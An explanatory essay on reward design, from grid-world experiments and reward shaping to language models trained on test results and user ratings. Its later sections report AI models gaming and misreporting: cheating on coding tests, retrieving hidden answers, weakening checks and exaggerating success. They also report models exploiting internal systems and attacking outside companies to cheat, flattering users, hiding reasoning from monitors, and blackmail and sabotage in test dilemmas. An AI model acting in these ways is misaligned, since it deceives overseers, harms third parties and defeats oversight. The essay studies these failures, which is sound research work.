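The designer of a classical learning machine writes its whole reward. Setting that reward, R, equal to the designer's objective, G, removes the designer's loss only if the machine then finds its optimal policy. Real machines often don't, because they learn from limited experience, plan a limited distance ahead and see only part of their surroundings. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, observe that researchers seldom ask whether a machine should have the same goals as its designer. In their experiments, machines with such limits often did better on G when their reward differed from it.

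### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the question through evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, yet animals eat because they are hungry and explore because they are curious. A reward can therefore serve an objective that it doesn't mention. Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward as

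R* = the reward function R with the highest expected G(h),

where h is the whole life of an agent that learns using R, in an environment drawn at random from those it may face. The agent tries to maximise R, and the designer scores the resulting life by G. If G is itself among the candidates, the optimal reward can't do worse than copying the objective. Whether it does better depends on the agent, because the definition holds the agent's learning method, memory and lifespan fixed.

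The main example is a machine on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger is worth 1 to the designer. Drinking is worth nothing to the designer, but the machine can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep going back to the water.

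Suppose the food is 5 steps from the water and every move succeeds. The machine then reaches the food before it gets thirsty 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and eats ten times on average before thirst stops it. At 16 steps, the greatest distance on this grid, it arrives in time on only 19 per cent of trips. A machine rewarded only for eating is slow to discover the value of water. It uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, the machine moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it got plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of food therefore has to spread back to the water one step at a time.

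Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions in simulated lives of 75,000 steps. The best one was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The machine is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. Thirst lowers the reward in that row by an extra 0.04 per step, so drinking raises the reward at once instead of only after a walk to the food. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only reward included a penalty for thirst, and results were best with a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the machine free of thirst far more often, but it then ate too little.

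The negative rewards also help the machine explore. Its estimates start near zero, so a small penalty makes each action it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. Singh and colleagues think a reward of exactly 0 for being hungry did very poorly because it lacked this effect. Changing that 0 to −0.01 lowers the reward by the same amount whenever the machine is hungry, and in an endless life it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Part of the improvement therefore came from faster learning, without changing which behaviour was best under the reward.

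In a second experiment, the machine had to open boxes to find food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of its life. A reward only for eating gave it no reason to practise opening them during that time. The best reward function penalised hunger less while a box was half open, so the machine practised on empty boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared.

The researchers could find these rewards only because they could score every simulated life by G, the designer's objective. The method helps a designer with a limited machine, but only if the designer can say what the objective is.

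### Planning a few steps ahead

Sorg and colleagues varied the limit on how far ahead a machine can plan. The machine moves around a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one, and when the machine eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer scores the machine by how many worms it eats. The machine can see where the worm is, but if the worm is further away than the machine can plan, no move appears to earn any reward, so it wanders at random.

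The researchers added a bonus for doing something the machine had not done lately:

R = β₁ × (1 if the machine has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the machine last took the same action in the same square. An action it took one step ago earns no bonus, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9β₂. The machine therefore searches the corridors systematically instead of going back and forth at random.

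From some squares, the machine has to plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. A machine that could plan that far did as well as possible with the designer's objective as its reward, so no bonus could help. A machine that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. At planning depths in between, the bonus helped greatly, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

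Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents never need a different reward. The reason is simple if the agent can always find the best policy for G: no other reward can lead to a higher score on G than that policy gets. But planning further doesn't remove every limit. In another version of the experiment, the machine could plan as far ahead as it liked but saw the worm only when it was on the same square. The averages work out to about these totals over 200,000 steps:

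| Machine | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Reward for worms only | 2 |
| Random moves | 1,200 |
| Reward for worms, plus the bonus | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 23,100 |

Here, the machine did far worse when its reward copied the designer's objective than when it moved at random. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the machine learned as if what it could see at the moment was all it needed to know. Once it had found a worm on a square, it kept predicting worms there and got stuck. The best reward gave the bonus almost seven times the weight of eating, which was enough to drive the machine away from its false predictions. The last machine in the table did better still because it remembered which corridors it had already checked.

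A different reward can also keep a machine away from places where it predicts poorly. Sorg and colleagues put a dark room in the middle of a grid, and the machine couldn't tell two of the room's squares apart. With the designer's objective as its reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because it predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Adding a penalty for places where its predictions were poor made it take the longer route around the room, and it ate more than six times as many worms. A rounded version of this reward worked almost as well in another grid, where a fan blew the machine back.

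The researchers built these small worlds to show the effect, so we can't tell from them how common it is. The fifth experiment used a standard task, in which a machine learns to swing up a jointed arm. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail in the machine's estimates except the coarsest. Trying thousands of reward functions is impractical for larger problems, so Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that improves the reward in small steps while the agent is running.

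### A bicycle that rode in circles

Engineers more often add to a reward to make learning faster. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program that has never reached the goal can't learn from a reward for reaching it, so in their first experiments they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but didn't penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The program earned the bonus on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

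Computer scientists use the term "reward shaping" for this use of extra rewards. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the same term for payments to an agent with its own aims, whereas here the bonus only guides the learner.

Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four places that leads to a goal. The machine gets a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Suppose the designer adds 3 whenever one of these other moves is towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back −1, so the machine gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If future rewards are not discounted, it can collect more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal.

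Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, avoids this mistake. Each state's potential, Φ(s), might be higher the closer the state is to the goal, and the bonus for a move from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1 and the machine goes round a loop of three states, from s₁ to s₂ to s₃ and back to s₁. The bonuses add up to

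[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the bonuses around a loop of any length sum to zero. If the four places in Klassen's row have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses it. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of -2, as it did before the designer added the bonuses. Likewise, a bicycle ridden in a circle would lose on one half of the circle whatever bonus it gained on the other.

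Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal. It lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best, and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

The ideal potential for a state would be the highest total reward the machine can expect from there. The best action would then have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the machine would need to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew these totals would have little need for the machine to learn, but a rough estimate can still help. On a grid where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and each step gives a reward of -1, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the estimate.

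The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will learn faster. Wiewiora (2011) proves that, for several learning methods, shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the machine's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much shaping helps depends on those estimates and on the task's other rewards, and that adding a constant to every potential can make it help more. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, adding 100 to every potential lowers the reward for each step by 1. The ranking of policies stays the same, but a machine whose estimates start at zero is more likely to try new actions.

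Shaping can't make up for a lasting limit, because a machine gradually unlearns its starting estimates. Singh and colleagues point out that the machine that couldn't see the worm needed its bonus for life. Given its mistaken picture of the world, the optimal policy for the designer's objective got it stuck, and a bonus that leaves optimal policies unchanged would eventually have led it back to that policy. The guarantee that optimal policies won't change is therefore a hindrance unless the machine can eventually learn the right policy.

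*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes in robot learning have relied on bonuses simpler than potential-based rewards. These simpler bonuses can change the optimal policy.

### Rewards tuned by hand

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. This approach can produce poor results. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws almost everywhere. Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it, yet even they add a bonus for exploration to one of their own machines.

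Booth and colleagues used the hungry and thirsty machine to test whether a reward that suits one learner also suits another. They trained Q-learning machines with 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by how often the machine was free of hunger. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One reward function gave 0.1 when the machine was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. It led to at least 86,000 steps without hunger on average with a discount factor of 0.8, but at most about 20,000 with 0.99.

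In a comparison of 107 reward functions across four learning algorithms, the rankings under different algorithms were also mostly unrelated. For two of the algorithms, the designer's objective itself ranked best, so a different reward is not always better, even for a machine with limits.

By definition, the optimal reward depends on the agent. Booth and colleagues show that a designer who switches to a better algorithm may therefore have to redesign the reward, and that a researcher who compares two algorithms using a reward tuned to one of them will get an unfair result.

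They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain objective, yet 97 per cent of the participants changed the reward. Of the participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward that failed when the food was as far as possible from the water, meaning that even a perfect learner would not have done what they intended.

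This usually happened because participants ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from best to worst and gave each a matching number, forgetting that the machine adds the numbers up. One participant chose −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. The order is sensible, but a machine that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.5 per step.

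Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. On a successful trip, the machine gets a reward of 4.5 on the way there, about 10 from eating and −0.45 on the thirsty walk back. The total is about 14 over 28 steps, or 0.5 per step, which is no better than staying at the water. On about six trips in ten, the machine gets thirsty before it reaches the food and receives much less. The best policy is therefore to stay and drink. If the food is only 3 steps away, a successful trip yields about 0.7 per step and the machine goes to eat, so a designer who tested only this layout would not notice the mistake.

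Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward, or tuned it too closely to one learner. All 15 had earlier tried a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than their final choice. One of them rejected a reward that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger and chose one that led to about 1,000 with the same algorithm. Their rewards didn't carry over to other learners, but this is not necessarily a mistake, because the participants had been asked to do well with an algorithm and settings of their own choice, and the test replaced both.

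Instead of writing a reward by hand, a designer can have a program learn one from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a sufficiently accurate learned reward guarantees a small loss. But a learned reward can have a low average error on its data and still lead to a policy with a large loss. This happens mainly because a machine trained on the learned reward moves into situations that were rare in the data, where the errors may be much larger.

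### Goals that no reward can express

We have assumed so far that the designer's objective can be written as a sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is true of all goals and purposes, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They start from the designer's preferences between histories, or sequences of events, and between gambles over histories. A reward function can express these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

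- The designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good. Someone who cannot weigh justice against mercy at all fails this condition.
- The preferences don't go round in a circle.
- If the designer prefers A to B, then the designer also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A designer who would not accept even the tiniest chance of a death for the sake of convenience fails this condition.
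- Adding the same step to the start of two histories can weaken the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but can't reverse it.

A limit on risk can break the third condition. Suppose a designer prefers fast deliveries but rejects any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of a crash. Plan A is fast with a risk of 0.8 per cent, and plan B is slow with a risk of 0.1 per cent, so the designer chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan is replaced with plan C, which has a risk of 1.4 per cent. The overall risk is 1.1 per cent with A and 0.75 per cent with B, so the designer switches to B, and no reward function can express both choices.

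The first four conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice, and they guarantee only that the designer can give each whole history a value, u. The fifth allows the designer to build that value up from rewards for single steps:

u(a step followed by a history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history).

Here the discount factor γ may differ from step to step.

A wish for variety can break the fifth condition. Suppose a teacher wants a tutoring program to alternate between reading and mathematics lessons. Which lesson the teacher prefers then depends on the previous one, so no fixed rewards for reading and mathematics can express the preference. The teacher can solve this by letting the program observe the previous lesson and rewarding each lesson that differs from it.

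## Language models trained on test results and user ratings

Nobody can write a rule that defines a good answer to whatever a person might type into a chatbot, the way a teacher can define exactly what counts as a change of lesson for a tutoring program. Developers therefore reward language models for proxies, such as test results and user ratings.

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

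For programming, the usual proxy is a set of tests. Developers copy a public software project from before a bug was fixed. The model reads a description of the bug and is rewarded if its fix passes hidden tests that the buggy version failed. Scoring needs no human judgement, so developers can train models this way on a huge scale. But tests check only part of what a program should do. A model can also pass by tampering with the tests, writing code that works only for the test cases, or finding and copying the original fix.

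For conversation, the proxy is often predicted approval. People compare or rate answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, and reward models can also give higher scores for irrelevant features. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells a case from OpenAI. The company built a reward model to give ChatGPT a nerdy personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned goblins more often, OpenAI used their answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

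### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

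OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it wrote that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

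Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, then

frank answer = 0.8 − 0.3w,

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w.

With w at 0.3, the frank answer scores 0.71 and the flattering answer 0.69. With w at 0.4, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering answer 0.72. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher and still carries more weight. If a developer makes several small changes, each of which would leave the frank answer ahead on its own, their combined effect can put the flattering answer ahead.

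Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured flattery. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

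The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to win quick approval will do well in a test of quick approval, whether or not its advice is good. The testers were few and had only their impressions to rely on, but those impressions at least did not depend on user ratings.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users rated it well. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should be closer to what users want, as it is for platforms that rank posts by engagement, though it is harder to measure. It remains uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison of models trained with and without that signal.

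### Coding models that look for the answer

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

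| Cheating attempts counted as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's ability. Because of reward hacking, the evaluators could no longer say how capable the model was.

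Rogero also cites other evaluators who found high rates of cheating. In February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. In June, the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding test. The auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions, rather than tests, for models that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It rated nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe cases. The three percentages are not comparable, because the first is a share of all attempts, the second a share of successful attempts and the third a share of ordinary coding sessions, but they do show that the problem extends beyond tests.

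Telling a model not to cheat has helped little. In a METR experiment from June 2025, the model hacked the reward 80 per cent of the time, both with the original instructions and when researchers added a request not to cheat. The rate was 70 per cent when they told the model that its work would help research on Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts. It was 95 per cent when they asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The smaller differences may be due to chance.

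Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would look for the answer even when it wasn't available. Gui gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. The models could read the code but had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later versions from the project's history. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. Typically, a model first tried to solve the task itself, got stuck, and then searched the project's history for the developers' later fix. If that failed, it searched the project's raw storage and then the rest of the computer. Models rarely did this on the easier problems.

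Some of these searches may have been innocent, though the searches for a future fix are harder to excuse. Gui's most serious category includes looking through installed software, and an honest engineer might well do that for one of the 20 tasks, which was about a mismatch between software packages.

A calculation suggests why difficulty matters so much. Under the basic training rule described earlier, a behaviour's probability increases in proportion to its current value multiplied by how far the behaviour's reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model cheats on 5 per cent of its attempts, and cheating passes the tests 90 per cent of the time.

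| | Honest work passes | Average reward | Push towards cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 95% | 0.9475 | 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.9475) = −0.002 |
| Hard task | 10% | 0.14 | 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.14) = +0.038 |

Training encourages cheating on hard tasks about 16 times as strongly as it discourages cheating on easy ones, where the effect is slight. A model that can tell when it is stuck will therefore tend to learn to work honestly until it gets stuck and then cheat, which is roughly what Gui saw. Gui also thinks the models learned this shortcut from training tasks that leaked their answers, and points out that different models searched in similar ways. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' behaviour and not from the companies' training records.

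It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and that a test called ImpossibleBench also found they generally do, except for Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its visible tests check each feature of a program separately, and its held-out tests combine the features as a real user would. Leading agents pass nearly all the visible tests but do worse on the held-out ones. This gap is larger for smaller models, and it grows by 28 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code size.

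*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but lack of skill could also produce it. A weak model may, without cheating, write parts that work separately but fail together. That could explain why smaller models look worse on *SpecBench* but better in studies that observe reward hacking directly. More capable models also get harder tasks, which make reward hacking more likely, so a fair comparison is difficult.

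It is much clearer what more capable models can do when they cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero reports that the models had already spent over two months exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems, first to pass messages and later to gain control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to use the same system. Training during those months probably reinforced this behavior, since the exploits were succeeding.

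METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because a developer who can see cheating would probably also notice worse behavior. It would worry more about a later model that showed few signs of misbehavior, because that model might have learned to hide them. Newer models are harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A low rate of detected cheating would therefore be weaker evidence of honesty in these models than in earlier ones.

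### Does a trained model want its reward?

When a language model's answer earns a high score, training changes the numbers inside the model so that similar answers become more likely. Unlike a pupil who earns a gold star, the model receives nothing, and once it is in use there may be no score at all. The developer's reward is therefore more like the process that produces the agent's own reward, R, than like an incentive, Δ, added to R.

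LaCroix (2026, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*) argues that an artificial agent has no values of its own, only the objectives that people program into it. On this view, an agent can conflict with its designer only because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. This account fits the grid-world agents, which explicitly estimated or planned for future reward, better than it fits language models, which may learn aims that differ from the reward their developers wrote.

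Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model's behaviour without becoming something the model seeks. Højmark and colleagues accept his basic point that a model can reliably do what earns reward without having any concept of reward. Training strengthens whatever led to the high score. They mention a program that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, so this worked in training, but the program did much worse on unfamiliar scans. It could have learned to do this without any concept of a score.

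The opposing view is that capable models will come to pursue reward itself. A model in training faces thousands of different tasks, and the best-scoring answers all satisfy the grader. "Work out what the grader rewards and do it" is a short rule that works in every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some similar aims are about as plausible, for the same reason. A model might aim to have each of its actions reinforced, or to get developers to deploy it, whatever its score.

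In Højmark and colleagues' experiment with promises, a late version of OpenAI's o3 followed the grader's supposed wishes, which supports the second view. Honesty could be a special case, so they also used the same kind of invented documents to test matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This difference makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

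The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each copy was trained to please. A simpler version, which used documents about only one party's wishes, had failed because the models assumed the other parties would want the same. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its tests raised the average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points.

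Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to hack from tasks that are not, and does so more as training proceeds. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This should not have affected a model that had only learned useful habits and did not use any idea of a grader.

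Reward-seeking does occur, and more training can increase it, but Turner's point still holds for much of what a model does. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a feature of a model in a particular kind of task, because the same model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Their method also doesn't show whether a model pleases the grader for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its aims. This matters to the designer because a model of the second kind would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect it.

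### What else a model learns from the same reward

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards changed models' behaviour well beyond the hacked tasks. According to Rogero's summary of the study, learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

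The misbehaviour was much less of a problem when the developers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The reward still favoured hacking, but the model was now following an instruction when it hacked. Why this works is poorly understood, and the method has known gaps. The result suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on what the rewarded act means in context, which the reward function does not specify.

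In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how good behaviour carries over. They placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions 22 per cent of the time. The researchers trained it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, or pieces of words.

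| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI resists and also discusses its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action had little effect until they included good reasons for it. Conversations in which the AI gave advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, using a small fraction of the text, even though the AI never had to resist temptation itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

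The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas. Anthropic had used the dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas. Training on the dilemmas had improved the test score more than the behaviour and made the test less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

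Training on documents helped even when they contained no examples to imitate. In one experiment, texts about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit of such training persisted after later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on how AIs are portrayed in its training data, including in science fiction. This fits the finding that Claude behaved worse in the dilemmas when the AI in the story had another name.

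Anthropic ran these experiments on its own older models, using invented dilemmas. Seven months later Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found some training that generalises after trying a good deal that did not. Developers can't yet be confident in advance whether training on a new set of examples will generalise.

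### Default attitudes to risk

Models also make choices that nobody specifically trained them to make. An investor might ask a model to pick a portfolio without saying how much risk is acceptable, so the model has to decide how much to take. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how twelve models make this decision. Each model chose from menus that listed the expected value and standard deviation of each investment's return, and had to answer with a single letter.

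A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If the options A and B have scores u(A) and u(B), and no other answer is likely, the model picks A with probability

e^(u(A)/τ) ÷ (e^(u(A)/τ) + e^(u(B)/τ)),

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With a score 1 higher for A, the model picks A 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. Economists have long used the same formula for human choices, but they have to infer the scores from what people choose. In open models, Buchanan and Foster could read them directly. For models whose workings are private, they estimated them from repeated choices.

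One menu offered a choice between an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent and an expected return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If a model values an investment at its expected return minus k times its variance, the two options are worth 0.05 − 0.01k and 0.12 − 0.04k, so the model takes the safer one if k is above 2.33. All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. An investor who switched to another company's model could therefore get a different portfolio from the same instructions.

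The models ranked investments consistently and almost never preferred one that was worse in every way. But the strength of their preferences shifted when an option moved to another place on the menu, or when the menu gained a third option that no sensible investor would choose. These shifts changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning at length first, so a model that does reason first might choose differently.

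Buchanan and Foster then trained an open model further to match each of several preset levels of risk aversion. Its choices came close to the targets. A designer who knows the right attitude to risk can therefore train a model to have it, at least for menus like these, whereas parents can only pay a child to act as if the park were dull.

### Telling a model what you want, or showing it

The designer first has to convey the right attitude. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Washington may get one with a very long stopover because they didn't think to rule that out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of conveying preferences. In the experiment, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was given a person's choices, another was given the instructions,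 and both predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

The copy that saw the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the copy that saw the instructions 71 per cent. The difference is reliable but amounts to less than half a choice in 13. More strikingly, two past choices were as informative as a person's written instructions. Instructions written by an AI that faced the same lotteries worked about as well as the choices, so the gap arose from people's difficulty in describing what they wanted, not from the written format.

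About half of the people did better by showing, a quarter did better by telling, and a quarter did equally well with either. They could not tell which group they were in. When they had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, they chose the more accurate one about half the time.

People's behaviour on social media was sometimes a worse guide to what they wanted than their stated wishes. The lottery choices were better to learn from because people made them deliberately, one at a time, with money at stake, and no one had designed the lotteries to hold their attention.

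### A contractor who saves on computing

A client who hires someone to do a job with AI may never learn which model did the work. A contractor paid by the token has a reason to let the model produce more text than the job needs, or to substitute a cheaper model without saying so. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a client who sees only the quality of the result and pays the contractor a share α of its value.

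Quality rises with the number of tokens x, but ever more slowly:

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

Here M is the best the model can do and k is how fast it gets there. If each token costs c, in the same units as quality, the contractor keeps αq − cx. The contractor adds tokens until one more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at

x = (1/k) × ln(α/t), where t = c ÷ (Mk).

The number t is the smallest share at which the contractor does any work. At this level of effort, quality is M(1 − t/α), and the client keeps (1 − α)M(1 − t/α). If only one model existed, the client would do best to offer a share of √t.

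A choice of models complicates this. Suppose a cheap model has M = 60 and t = 0.04, and a strong one has M = 90 and t = 0.09. The contractor's profit from each model is M(α − t − t × ln(α/t)). The cheap model is more profitable until the share α reaches about 41.6 per cent.

| Contractor's share | Model the contractor uses | Quality | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cheap | 48 | 38.4 |
| 30% | Cheap | 52 | 36.4 |
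| 41% | Cheap | 54 | 31.9 |
| 42% | Strong | 71 | 41.0 |
| 50% | Strong | 74 | 36.9 |

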